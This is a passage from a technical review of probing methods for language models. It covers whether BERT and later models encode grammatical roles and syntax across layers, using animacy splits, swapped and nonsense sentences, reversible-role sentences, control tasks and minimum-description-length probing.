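### Sorting by animacy instead

The circularity would disappear if the groups came from something other than a probe. Animacy is the natural choice, since animate nouns tend to be subjects and agents. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models (2026)* points out that animacy often has no visible marker in the text, so human annotators would need to label it. Taking the labels from the model instead would bring back some of the circularity. Those labels might also be unreliable, since the components the paper identified as handling animacy transferred unevenly between datasets and models.

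With human animacy labels, the static probe's accuracy on inanimate subjects could be 30%, for example, rather than 0% by definition. Noise in a probe also couldn't affect how the nouns were grouped. However, animacy is a cruder cue than word meaning as a whole. *Approach* and *umbrella* are both inanimate, but one may be a subject much more often than the other.

The 2021 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues used annotated animacy, but only for one high-performing layer, layer 10 of multilingual BERT. Most of its probes reached more than 90% accuracy somewhere between layers 7 and 10. At layer 10, being animate raised a noun's predicted probability of being a transitive subject by 16%, after controlling for the noun's actual role. So word meaning still affected the probes' answers at a layer where they were accurate. This agrees with the recovery in the 2022 study but suggests that the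 recovery is incomplete. An animacy split at every layer would show whether the effect shrinks with depth.

The same study found that probes classified the subjects of passive clauses with low confidence, even in layers where they reliably separated ordinary subjects from objects. In the training data, the subject nearly always performed the action as well, so a probe could learn to detect either property or a mixture of the two. Some linguists think that subjecthood is a matter of degree, and that a noun is more of a subject if it does something and is what the sentence is about. On that view, a lower probability for *umbrella* than for *man* may be correct, though it is a mistake if the probe is supposed to detect the grammatical relation in the annotations, which is how the 2022 study scored it.

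### The claim that layers follow a fixed order

The split also matters for the pipeline hypothesis about BERT's layers (the classical order of surface features, then syntax, then meaning). Its best-known version comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained a series of probes for each of eight tasks. The probe for layer $\ell$ could use that layer and all the layers below it, so the difference

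$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

measures how much layer $\ell$ adds. They then summarised each task by its "expected layer", the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Part-of-speech tags came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

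The sum starts at layer 1, so it leaves out whatever the probe can already get right from static embeddings at layer 0, including 89% of part-of-speech tags. But it still includes cases that need only one or two neighbouring words, and those can dominate it. Suppose a task's easy cases become readable at layer 2 and its hard cases at layer 10. If 90% of the cases are easy, the expected layer is 2.8. If half are easy, it is 6. Two tasks could therefore have different expected layers only because one dataset contained more easy cases. Tenney and colleagues saw part of this problem. They attributed the largest gains on many tasks, which came in the first few layers, to "heuristic shortcuts" and suggested that harder cases might be resolved much later.

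In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) showed that the mix of test examples can reverse the order in which two tasks appear across BERT's layers. They sorted the examples for seven probing tasks by context length, which is how much text a probe needs to make its prediction. At every context length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities (labelling names as people, places and so on). But the order reversed if the dependency examples all had long contexts and the named-entity examples all had short ones.

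By varying the mix of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks. The data rule out most of the 5,040 possible orders, but they don't establish a single one, which a claim about *the* order in which BERT processes language would require.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) responded to the pipeline hypothesis in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They reanalysed another 2019 study, by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had reported the same order. The correlation between this order and each task's best layer was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the surface tasks it fell to 0.27, so most of the apparent order came from low layers being best for surface features. The exact best layer also often meant little, because accuracy barely differed between layers. For identifying a sentence's tense, it differed by at most 0.3 points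 between layers 6 and 11.

Niu and colleagues' more fundamental criticism is that a high expected layer can mean that a task's gains are spread across the network instead of concentrated in late layers. If each of 24 layers added the same amount, the expected layer would be 12.5, even though the layers around that point contributed no more than any others. For the three most semantic tasks, the gains were spread over nearly the whole network. Expected layer correlated very strongly with the classical order (0.93), but so did the evenness of a task's gains across layers (0.87 in absolute value). In six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came at layer 1.

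They also built a probe that could weight the layers differently for each sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, and in six of ten tasks the standard deviation was more than one layer. Tenney and colleagues had noticed something similar in individual examples. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled *toronto* as a place. In higher layers, after identifying it as the thing that got smoked, they labelled it as an organisation (the sports team). *Toronto* is atypical here because the word on its own suggests a city.

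Grammatical role shows the same problem within a single task. It looks like a word-level property available from the start for typical nouns, but like a property of the middle layers for atypical ones. A single expected layer for grammatical role would therefore depend on the dataset's mix of typical and atypical nouns. However, the atypical curve fits a weaker version of the pipeline hypothesis, in which the vectors mostly reflect word meaning in the early layers and context matters more in later ones. This version doesn't require syntax to be finished before meaning starts.

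### Layer profiles since 2022

That debate is now over, and almost all of it concerned BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformers and reaches a conclusion close to the weaker version. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to read, the most common answer was the middle layers. The studies typically described these layers as having stronger information about syntax, not as the only place to find it. Graichen and colleagues favour a gradual, overlapping change across layers over a strict pipeline. But their count depends on whatever averaging the original studies did, and BERT and its variants still account for 58% of the results in their database.

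*Derivational Probing* (2025) looked at parts of a sentence instead of whole tasks. In BERT, links within small phrases, such as "a major stir", had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. This fits the 2022 result, since a probe that can't use word meaning needs information about how a noun relates to its verb. But the paper uses the same expected-layer formula, so its numbers also depend on how many links were easy to guess.

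In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied a far larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, without training probes. They compared the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". With the word vectors kept in order, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Paraphrases were dissimilar in the early layers and similar in the central ones. Acevedo and colleagues regard this as partial confirmation of the pipeline order.

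The early similarity in syntax may come from BERT's static embeddings, which were enough to predict 89% of part-of-speech tags. Two sentences with matching tags could therefore look alike before the model has done any syntactic processing. Sentences full of words in less common uses, such as *love* as a noun and *chef* as a verb, would test the early layers better.

Probes for the same property can also show opposite trends across layers in models of similar size. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) used probes to separate idiomatic sentences from conventional ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distinction was weak in the early layers and easy to detect from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma-3-1B, it was clearest at the input and early layers and then faded. High accuracy at the input suggests that the probe could identify many of the idioms from particular words. Testing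 it on sentences that use the same words literally would help check this.

A probing score that rises with depth can still come from a shortcut. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), McGovern, Craig and colleagues used Llama 3 vectors to find passages in Augustine's sermons with parallel wording or structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from about 0.74 in the first three layers to about 0.93 around layers 8 and 9. But a baseline that used only the distance between passages scored 0.98, because parallel passages are usually close together, so the rise may reflect distance rather than a gradually built representation of rhetorical structure. Testing whether the later layers contain more than distance would require parallel passages that are far apart and neighbouring passages that aren't parallel.

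## Does word order explain the result? Swapped, scrambled and reversible sentences

In "The umbrella protected the man", probes on BERT's later layers usually recognised *umbrella* as the subject, although the word by itself suggests an object. Attention must have added something to its vector that the early layers lacked. There are three candidates:

- The other words in the sentence. Umbrellas protect men more often than men protect umbrellas, so *protected* and *man* could give the answer away in any order.
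- The noun's rough position. English subjects usually come early, so a probe could do fairly well by checking whether a noun is near the start.
- Syntax. The vector could reflect which noun is the subject of *protected*, which in English depends on the exact order of the words.

Word order may well have contributed little. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) found that 75% to 90% of BERT-based classifiers' correct predictions on many standard tasks stayed the same after the input was randomly shuffled. Information about word order also doesn't require syntax. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) found such information even in models trained on shuffled text.

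Researchers can test the candidates by changing one thing about the sentences and keeping the rest:

| Test | What it keeps | What it changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the subject and object | Every word | The order of the two nouns | The other words |
| Shuffle words by up to two places | Every word and its rough position | The exact order | Rough position |
| Replace words with nonsense | Word order and endings | Word meaning | Any explanation based on meaning |

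### Swapping the subject and object

Papadimitriou and colleagues searched their annotated text for verbs whose subject and direct object were both nouns, not pronouns. The two nouns had to be both singular or both plural, and neither could be part of a compound or a full name. They then swapped only these two nouns. For example, "The chef chopped the onion" would become "The onion chopped the chef". They tested their existing probes on both versions.

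A probe that had information about all the words but not their order would give *onion* the same probability of being a subject in both sentences. It would classify *onion* correctly in one and incorrectly in the other, so its accuracy over such pairs would be exactly 50%. In BERT's higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy. They gave the same words a much higher average probability of being subjects when the words were subjects in the swapped sentences than when they were objects in the originals. The other words can't explain this difference on their own, because they are the same in both versions.

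The probabilities also diverged in GPT-2, whose vectors for subjects couldn't have reflected the later words anyway.

The researchers chose not to require the original nouns to be typical. In "The onion made the chef cry", both nouns are in unexpected roles, but the sentence makes far more sense than "The chef made the onion cry". Swapping is meant to make the whole combination of words suggest the wrong answer, which is a harder test than a single misleading noun.

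Swapping two words doesn't always make a sentence strange. The study includes a random sample of ten swapped sentences, and some are as strange as intended ("A hand raises her girl"). But "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy", in which *painting* and *art* have changed places, reads normally. Another example, "When the inches become a few plants tall", comes from a sentence in which *inches* was part of a measurement rather than an ordinary object. A high average over the swapped sentences could therefore include some easy ones, although a probe that ignored order would still score 50% on the pairs.

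The swap also changes each noun's position. *Onion* is the fifth word in the original and the second in the swapped version, so a probe could get both right by treating early nouns as subjects.

### Moving words by up to two places

To test whether rough word position is enough to identify atypical subjects and objects, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested new probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled, moving none more than two places. A noun near the start of a long sentence therefore stayed near the start. The new probes' accuracy stayed high on typical nouns through the layers but was close to chance on atypical ones, which suggests that rough position is not enough.

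Shuffling can destroy even rough word position in very short sentences. In "Chefs chop onions", every order is within the limit, and half of the orders put *onions* before *chefs*. Longer sentences are less affected. "The chef chopped the onion" has 31 arrangements within the limit, including the original, and only 3 put *onion* before *chef* (such as "The chopped onion chef the"). If all 31 are equally likely, the rule that the first noun is the subject still works about 90% of the time. So many shuffled sentences still contained a good clue to the roles, but the probes didn't recover it from the vectors.

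This is good evidence that rough position isn't the whole explanation, but it has two weaknesses. Shuffled text is very unlike BERT's training data, so the model may not produce its usual vectors, and the ones it does produce may lack any position information that would have helped in a normal sentence. The researchers also report the shuffled results for typical and atypical nouns, not for swapped pairs, so the test is only indirect evidence about why the swapped nouns diverged.

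Shuffling also disrupts both syntax and simpler rules about neighbouring words, such as "a noun just before a verb is its subject", so it can't separate the two. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, separated position from structure more directly in GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI with downloadable weights. They edited the model's vectors so that it would respond as if an adjective had moved. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving *popular* in front of *librarian* takes it from the fifth position to the eighth. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move covers the same positions, but the grammatical roles where it starts and ends differ from those in the first sentence.

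If the vectors encoded only position, an edit designed for one sentence would work on the other. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentence they were designed for. On the other sentence, they worked at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 comparisons, though in one they reached 61%. GPT-OSS's vectors evidently contain structural information beyond position. That makes the syntactic explanation of the BERT result more plausible, but GPT-OSS is a much newer and larger model than BERT.

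### Taking word meaning away

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed word meaning rather than making it misleading. They made "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, by replacing words in 1,398 annotated English sentences wherever they had an invented word of the right grammatical form. The grammar stayed the same, so a probe that had learned only syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

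They trained two probes on normal sentences to predict which words are linked in a sentence's grammatical tree. On the nonsense sentences, one probe's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT). BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of static word vectors and positions.

The other probe predicted how far apart each pair of words was in the tree. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that used only sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

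These results show that the probes relied partly on meaning, but they don't show how much syntax the models represent. Maudslay and Cotterell say the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes. They say a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they didn't have enough invented words to do that.

GPT-2 may also have been at a particular disadvantage. When a model split a word into fragments, the researchers used the vector for the first fragment, and models probably split many invented words. GPT-2's vector for a first fragment can't reflect the rest of the word, including an ending such as *-ed* that could identify a verb.

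In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced content words in sentences from five languages with other real words that occur in the same grammatical context. English-speaking annotators judged 78% of the resulting sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method. Probes kept most of their accuracy on these sentences, which the researchers take as a sign that the probes learn syntax independently of meaning.

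That conclusion relies on an average over links that vary widely in difficulty. Linking *the* to the noun after it is easy in any sentence, and replacing the noun doesn't make it harder. Maudslay and Cotterell had already warned that many easy links can hide mistakes on a few hard ones. A separate score for the links between verbs and their subjects and objects would be more informative.

Work on newer models has the same difficulty in isolating syntax. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller's *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the components that most affected models' judgements of whether a sentence followed a rule. In models including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the components for natural grammar differed from those for artificial rules such as "put *doesn't* in fifth place", and were also active on nonsense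 words. But all the ungrammatical sentences in the natural-grammar tests came from swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject that sentence because "chapter a" is an odd pair, without analysing the whole sentence.

A probe that separates subjects from objects using only word meaning would score about 50% on nonsense words, which have no meaning for it to use, but close to 0% on atypical nouns, whose meanings suggest the wrong role. Atypical cases therefore expose the shortcut more clearly. They can also come from ordinary text, though this is much less true of swapped sentences like "A hand raises her girl", since a language model would rarely have seen similar sentences in training.

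### Lawyers who save authors

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly do the action. The researchers started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and wrote four versions of each. Two versions kept the main words. One was passive with the same meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), and the other was active with the roles reversed ("the author saved the lawyer"). The other two versions used near-synonyms, as in "the attorney rescued the writer".

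The researchers represented each sentence by one vector. In GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon (an 8-billion-parameter model), this was the vector of the full stop, and in BERT it was the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole text. They compared sentences using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In all four models, "the author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than the passive sentence that kept the original's meaning. The 95% interval for the share of sentence sets with this pattern was 77% to 91% in Llama 2 and higher in the other three.

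The ratings of 117 people showed the opposite pattern. The participants rated the passive version as more similar to the original than the reversed version was, and about as similar as the active version with near-synonyms.

Comparing whole vectors could miss information about roles that takes up only a small part of them, so the second experiment used a trained classifier. Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about someone giving something to someone else. Each set used 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and each structure appeared twice, with the giver and recipient swapped. A linear classifier received the difference between two sentences' vectors and predicted whether the roles matched. The researchers trained it on 10 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible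 pairs of test structures.

Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance is 50%. GPT-2's fifth layer did best, with a 95% interval of 59.4% to 66.7%. Its accuracy varied widely around the average, from 32% to 99.5%, depending on which structures the researchers held out, and was at or below chance for nearly 35% of the choices.

The roles were much easier to read from BERT's attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights for how much every word draws on the others. The classifier reached 79% when given the weights from the best of BERT's 144 heads. In most structures, the verb in that head attended more to the giver than to the receiver. The researchers didn't run this analysis on the other models, whose words can't attend to later ones.

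For comparison, 70.3% of human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles. But this doesn't measure how well people understood the sentences. Someone who knows exactly who gave the milk to whom may still think two sentences are similar because they're about the same man, woman and milk.

### Why both studies can be right

The 2022 study found that later layers represent grammatical role even when word meaning is misleading, while Denning and colleagues found little information about roles in the vectors they tested. The main reason these results are compatible is that cosine similarity and a trained probe measure different things. Suppose that, for a given pair of nouns, a share $\rho$ of a sentence vector's squared length lies along a direction whose sign shows who did what to whom. Reversing the roles flips that part and leaves the rest unchanged,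 so the similarity between the two sentences is

$$(1-\rho) - \rho = 1 - 2\rho.$$

If roles account for 2% of the squared length, reversing them gives a similarity of 0.96. If the difference between active and passive accounts for 10%, changing only the syntax gives 0.80. The reversed sentence is closer to the original than the sentence with changed syntax, as in the first experiment, yet a linear probe could still read the roles perfectly from the sign of the role component.

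The second experiment did use a trained classifier, but the classifier's task was harder than labeling nouns. Suppose one number in each sentence's vector is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 if the roles match, and +2 or −2 if they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. No linear classifier can separate 0 from both +2 and −2. If both orders are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed 75% even with this perfect feature. This limit can't be the whole explanation, since BERT's best attention head scored 79% with the same kind of classifier. Still, a low score on this task is weak evidence that the roles are missing from the vectors.

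The studies also probed different vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues probed those of the nouns, whereas Denning and colleagues relied mainly on a single vector for the whole sentence. The attention result suggests that the nouns are better to probe. A head computes its weights from the word vectors that enter its layer, so if the giver can be identified from the weights, those word vectors must together contain that information.

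Even the full stop can contain more than the linear classifier found. McCoy and colleagues trained a small transformer to reconstruct a sentence from the full stop's vector alone. The transformer always distinguished "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain", at every layer tested in seven models, including a larger GPT-2. But these sentences all had the same structure, so it only had to recover the words in order. For more complex sentences, a description of the vectors based on word positions worked much better than one based on syntax. A powerful decoder could work out who did what from a vector like that, while a linear classifier would struggle whenever the structure changed.

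The two studies also examine different roles. The 2022 study left out passive subjects, so its probes could succeed without distinguishing the grammatical subject from whoever performs the action.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could identify who does the action when position varies independently of role, using sets such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". In one Qwen model and two Gemma models, a linear probe on the sentence's last vector was 97.5% to 98.9% accurate for noun pairs seen in training. On a pair held out of training, accuracy fell to 28.3%. This is well below chance, which they attribute to the probing set-up. Probes on the vector at the noun itself were 59.4% to 64.4% accurate on new pairs.

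So an average of 98% over familiar nouns doesn't show that the probe found a general representation of who acts. But the main experiment used only three pairs of nouns, so the probe could fit them without learning a rule that works for others. In the Qwen model, a probe restricted to a small random part of the noun's vector transferred better (71.3%) than one that could use the whole vector (59.4%). This suggests that the larger probe had fitted details specific to its training nouns.

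Reversible sentences are neutral rather than atypical, because the words alone suggest neither answer. A probe that does badly on them hasn't recovered the roles from context, but one that does well might still fail on "The onion chopped the chef", where the contextual information has to outweigh a strong expectation from the words.

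## Control tasks: how much of the accuracy belongs to the probe

The probe that scored about 98% on familiar noun pairs but 28% on a new pair had evidently learned something about the familiar nouns in particular. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by learning about particular words, using a task that can be solved only by memorising them.

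### Random labels for words

The method starts from an ordinary probing task and replaces its labels:

1. Draw a random label for each word type, from the same set of labels as the real task.
2. Give that label to every token of the type, in both training and test sentences, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

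Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}.$$

Take part-of-speech tagging, with "Love is blind" and "Love your neighbour" as the training sentences. The random draw might come out like this:

| Word type | Real tag | Random label |
|---|---|---|
| *love* | Noun in the first sentence, verb in the second | Preposition |
| *is* | Verb | Adjective |
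| *blind* | Adjective | Noun |
| *your* | Determiner | Noun |
| *neighbour* | Noun | Verb |

Suppose we now test the probe on "Your neighbour is generous". If it has memorised the random labels, it will correctly label the first three words "noun, verb, adjective", but it can only guess the label for *generous*, which wasn't in the training sentences. On the real task, it could still label *generous* correctly as an adjective, because the vector may reflect the word's meaning or its place after *is*. If a probe gets 95% of real tags and 60% of random labels right over a large test set, its selectivity is the difference, 35 points.

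Hewitt and Liang drew the random labels in proportion to how common the real tags are, so guessing the most common label helps about equally in both tasks. The best strategy on the control task is to look up each word's label and guess for new words. If 5% of test tokens are new words and a fifth of those guesses are right, control accuracy can't exceed 96%.

### How much the probes could memorise

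The experiments used ELMo, a language model from 2018 that isn't a transformer. Its layer 0 represents each word without context, and two further layers process the sentence word by word in both directions. The researchers trained probes on layer 1, using about 40,000 sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags. None of the probes in this table used dropout, a technique that sets some of a probe's inputs to zero at random during training:

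| Probe on ELMo's layer 1 | Real tags (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random labels. The two probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the one with the hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels, so using one doesn't rule out memorising.

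A probe's number of parameters is a poor guide to how well it can learn random labels. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 parameters, while a probe with 10 hidden units has about 11,000. The smaller probe still predicted the random labels more accurately.

The second task was to find each word's parent in the grammatical tree, such as the verb for its subject. Random tags don't fit this task, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: its parent is always itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. A bilinear probe (the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, so it learned the made-up rules slightly better than English grammar.

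Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting the probes:

- **Smaller hidden layers or lower rank** worked well for part-of-speech tags, at little cost in accuracy. Rank 10 means that a linear probe first reduces the vector to ten numbers.
- **Weight decay**, which penalises large weights, worked best for grammatical parents. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.
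- **Fewer training sentences** worked for part-of-speech tags, but badly reduced accuracy on grammatical parents.
- **Dropout** was the most popular method at the time and mostly failed on hidden-layer probes. For tags, it lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. It did help the bilinear probe, whose selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7.
- **Stopping training early** made little difference for tags, but helped hidden-layer probes on grammatical parents.

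(The first item covers two of the six, since one applies to hidden-layer probes and the other to linear ones.)

The extra capacity also changed the mistakes that probes made on real tags. Hidden-layer probes often labelled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotation treats it as singular. Linear probes did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probes detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them into a tag that the model's vector didn't support. But the hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment".

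### The better layer depends on the measure

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's layer 1 (97.2%) than on layer 2 (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4, against 26.0 on layer 1). So control accuracy fell from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2, ten times the drop in part-of-speech accuracy.

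Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, so probes there can make more use of word identity to predict the tag. If so, layer 1's slightly higher accuracy needn't mean that it represents parts of speech better. But layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents them better either, because a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise, which adds no information about their parts of speech.

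The same subtraction is more informative when accuracies are nearly equal. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as layer 2's, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The probes could recognise words much more easily in the untrained network's vectors than in layer 2's. Probes on layer 2 plausibly made up for this disadvantage by using something the model had learned from context.

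For grammatical parents, the bilinear probe had higher accuracy on layer 1 than on layer 2 (89.7% against 84.5%) and higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). So selectivity isn't always higher on the later layer.

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) plotted selectivity for part-of-speech tags across the layers of seven models, in six languages. Selectivity was low in early layers, rose through the middle ones, levelled off and then fell slightly at the end. The rise may mean that information about parts of speech builds up with depth, but selectivity also rises if control accuracy falls while real accuracy stays the same. Selectivity across layers is therefore hard to interpret without seeing both accuracies.

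### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The sender must send all the labels in as few bits as possible. A label takes about 0.01 bits to send if the receiver's probe gives it a probability of 0.99, 1 bit if the probability is 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01.

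At first there is no trained probe, so the sender transmits a small block of labels at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have gone across. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y \mid x)},$$

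where $|B_1|$ is the number of examples in the first block, $x$ is a vector, $y$ is its label, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data and the last was half of it. A probe that eventually becomes accurate but needs a great deal of data gives a long code, because its early predictions are poor.

In a second version, the sender transmits the probe itself along with the labels:

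$$L = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{probe}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y \mid x)}\Big]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

Here $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over those weights that both sides agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the length of the description of how training changed the probe, so it is larger for a more complicated probe. The two versions gave similar results, although one gives a longer description when the probe needs more data and the other when the probe is more complex.

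Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data and their probe with two hidden layers. These are the results for the first version, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags. That is because a random label depends only on the word, which layer 0 identifies, whereas a real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 doesn't have. The random labels still took 75% more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn each word's label separately, while real tags have patterns that carry over from one word to another.

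Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With ten probe designs at layer 0, the real tags had the shorter code every time, but comparing accuracies gave what Voita and Titov consider the wrong answer in eight cases. Changing the random seed could swap the order of layers 1 and 2 on accuracy, but not on code length.

Layer 1 has the shortest code length for parts of speech, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity. The two measures disagree because selectivity subtracts performance on the control task, not because one uses accuracy and the other uses bits. Subtracting the real code length from the control code length also favors layer 2, with a difference of 602 compared with 419 for layer 1. The code length of the real tags seems the better measure of which layer makes parts of speech easiest to learn, since it doesn't reward a layer for making word identity harder to recover.

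### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a control but object to this one. A control task gives *love* the same label everywhere, so it has none of the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult, and no method can do better on it than a lookup table. They also question penalising memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language. Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They think the remedy for mistakes like the one about *Systems* is a more accurate probe.

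This is a good argument against choosing probes by selectivity alone, but a weaker one against using control accuracy as a warning. A layer profile is meant to show what changes between layers, but a probe that has memorised each word's usual tag will do well at any layer where the words are recognisable.

Pimentel and colleagues' alternative is a control function, which changes the vectors instead of the labels, for example by replacing each contextual vector with a fixed one for its word type. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two kinds of control are nearly equivalent. They also defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the representation encodes and what the probe learns. A probe's cross-entropy error splits into three parts:

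$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The error falls as the representation $R$ carries more information about the label $T$, and as the probe's predictions $q$ get closer to the best possible ones $p$. Zhu and Rudzicz identify the first with a rich representation and the second with a probe that has learned the task. The gap between $q$ and $p$ can't be less than zero, so even a perfect probe can't make up for missing information. Two probes can therefore score differently on the same vectors, but the formula doesn't show that a probe could succeed on new data when the vectors lack the information.

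Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also show less agreement between the two criteria than their summary suggests. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Belinkov's review repeats their claim that the criteria agree closely. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18). Such low correlations seem a better reason to distrust all of these rankings than to treat any two of them as interchangeable.

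A different problem came up in an experiment by Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. Instead of training a classifier on GPT-2's vectors, they put trainable vectors in front of the input and had GPT-2 itself produce the label. They compared this with two ordinary probes, and repeated everything on a GPT-2 with random weights:

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2, random labels (%) | Random GPT-2, real tags (%) | Random GPT-2, random labels (%) |
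|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

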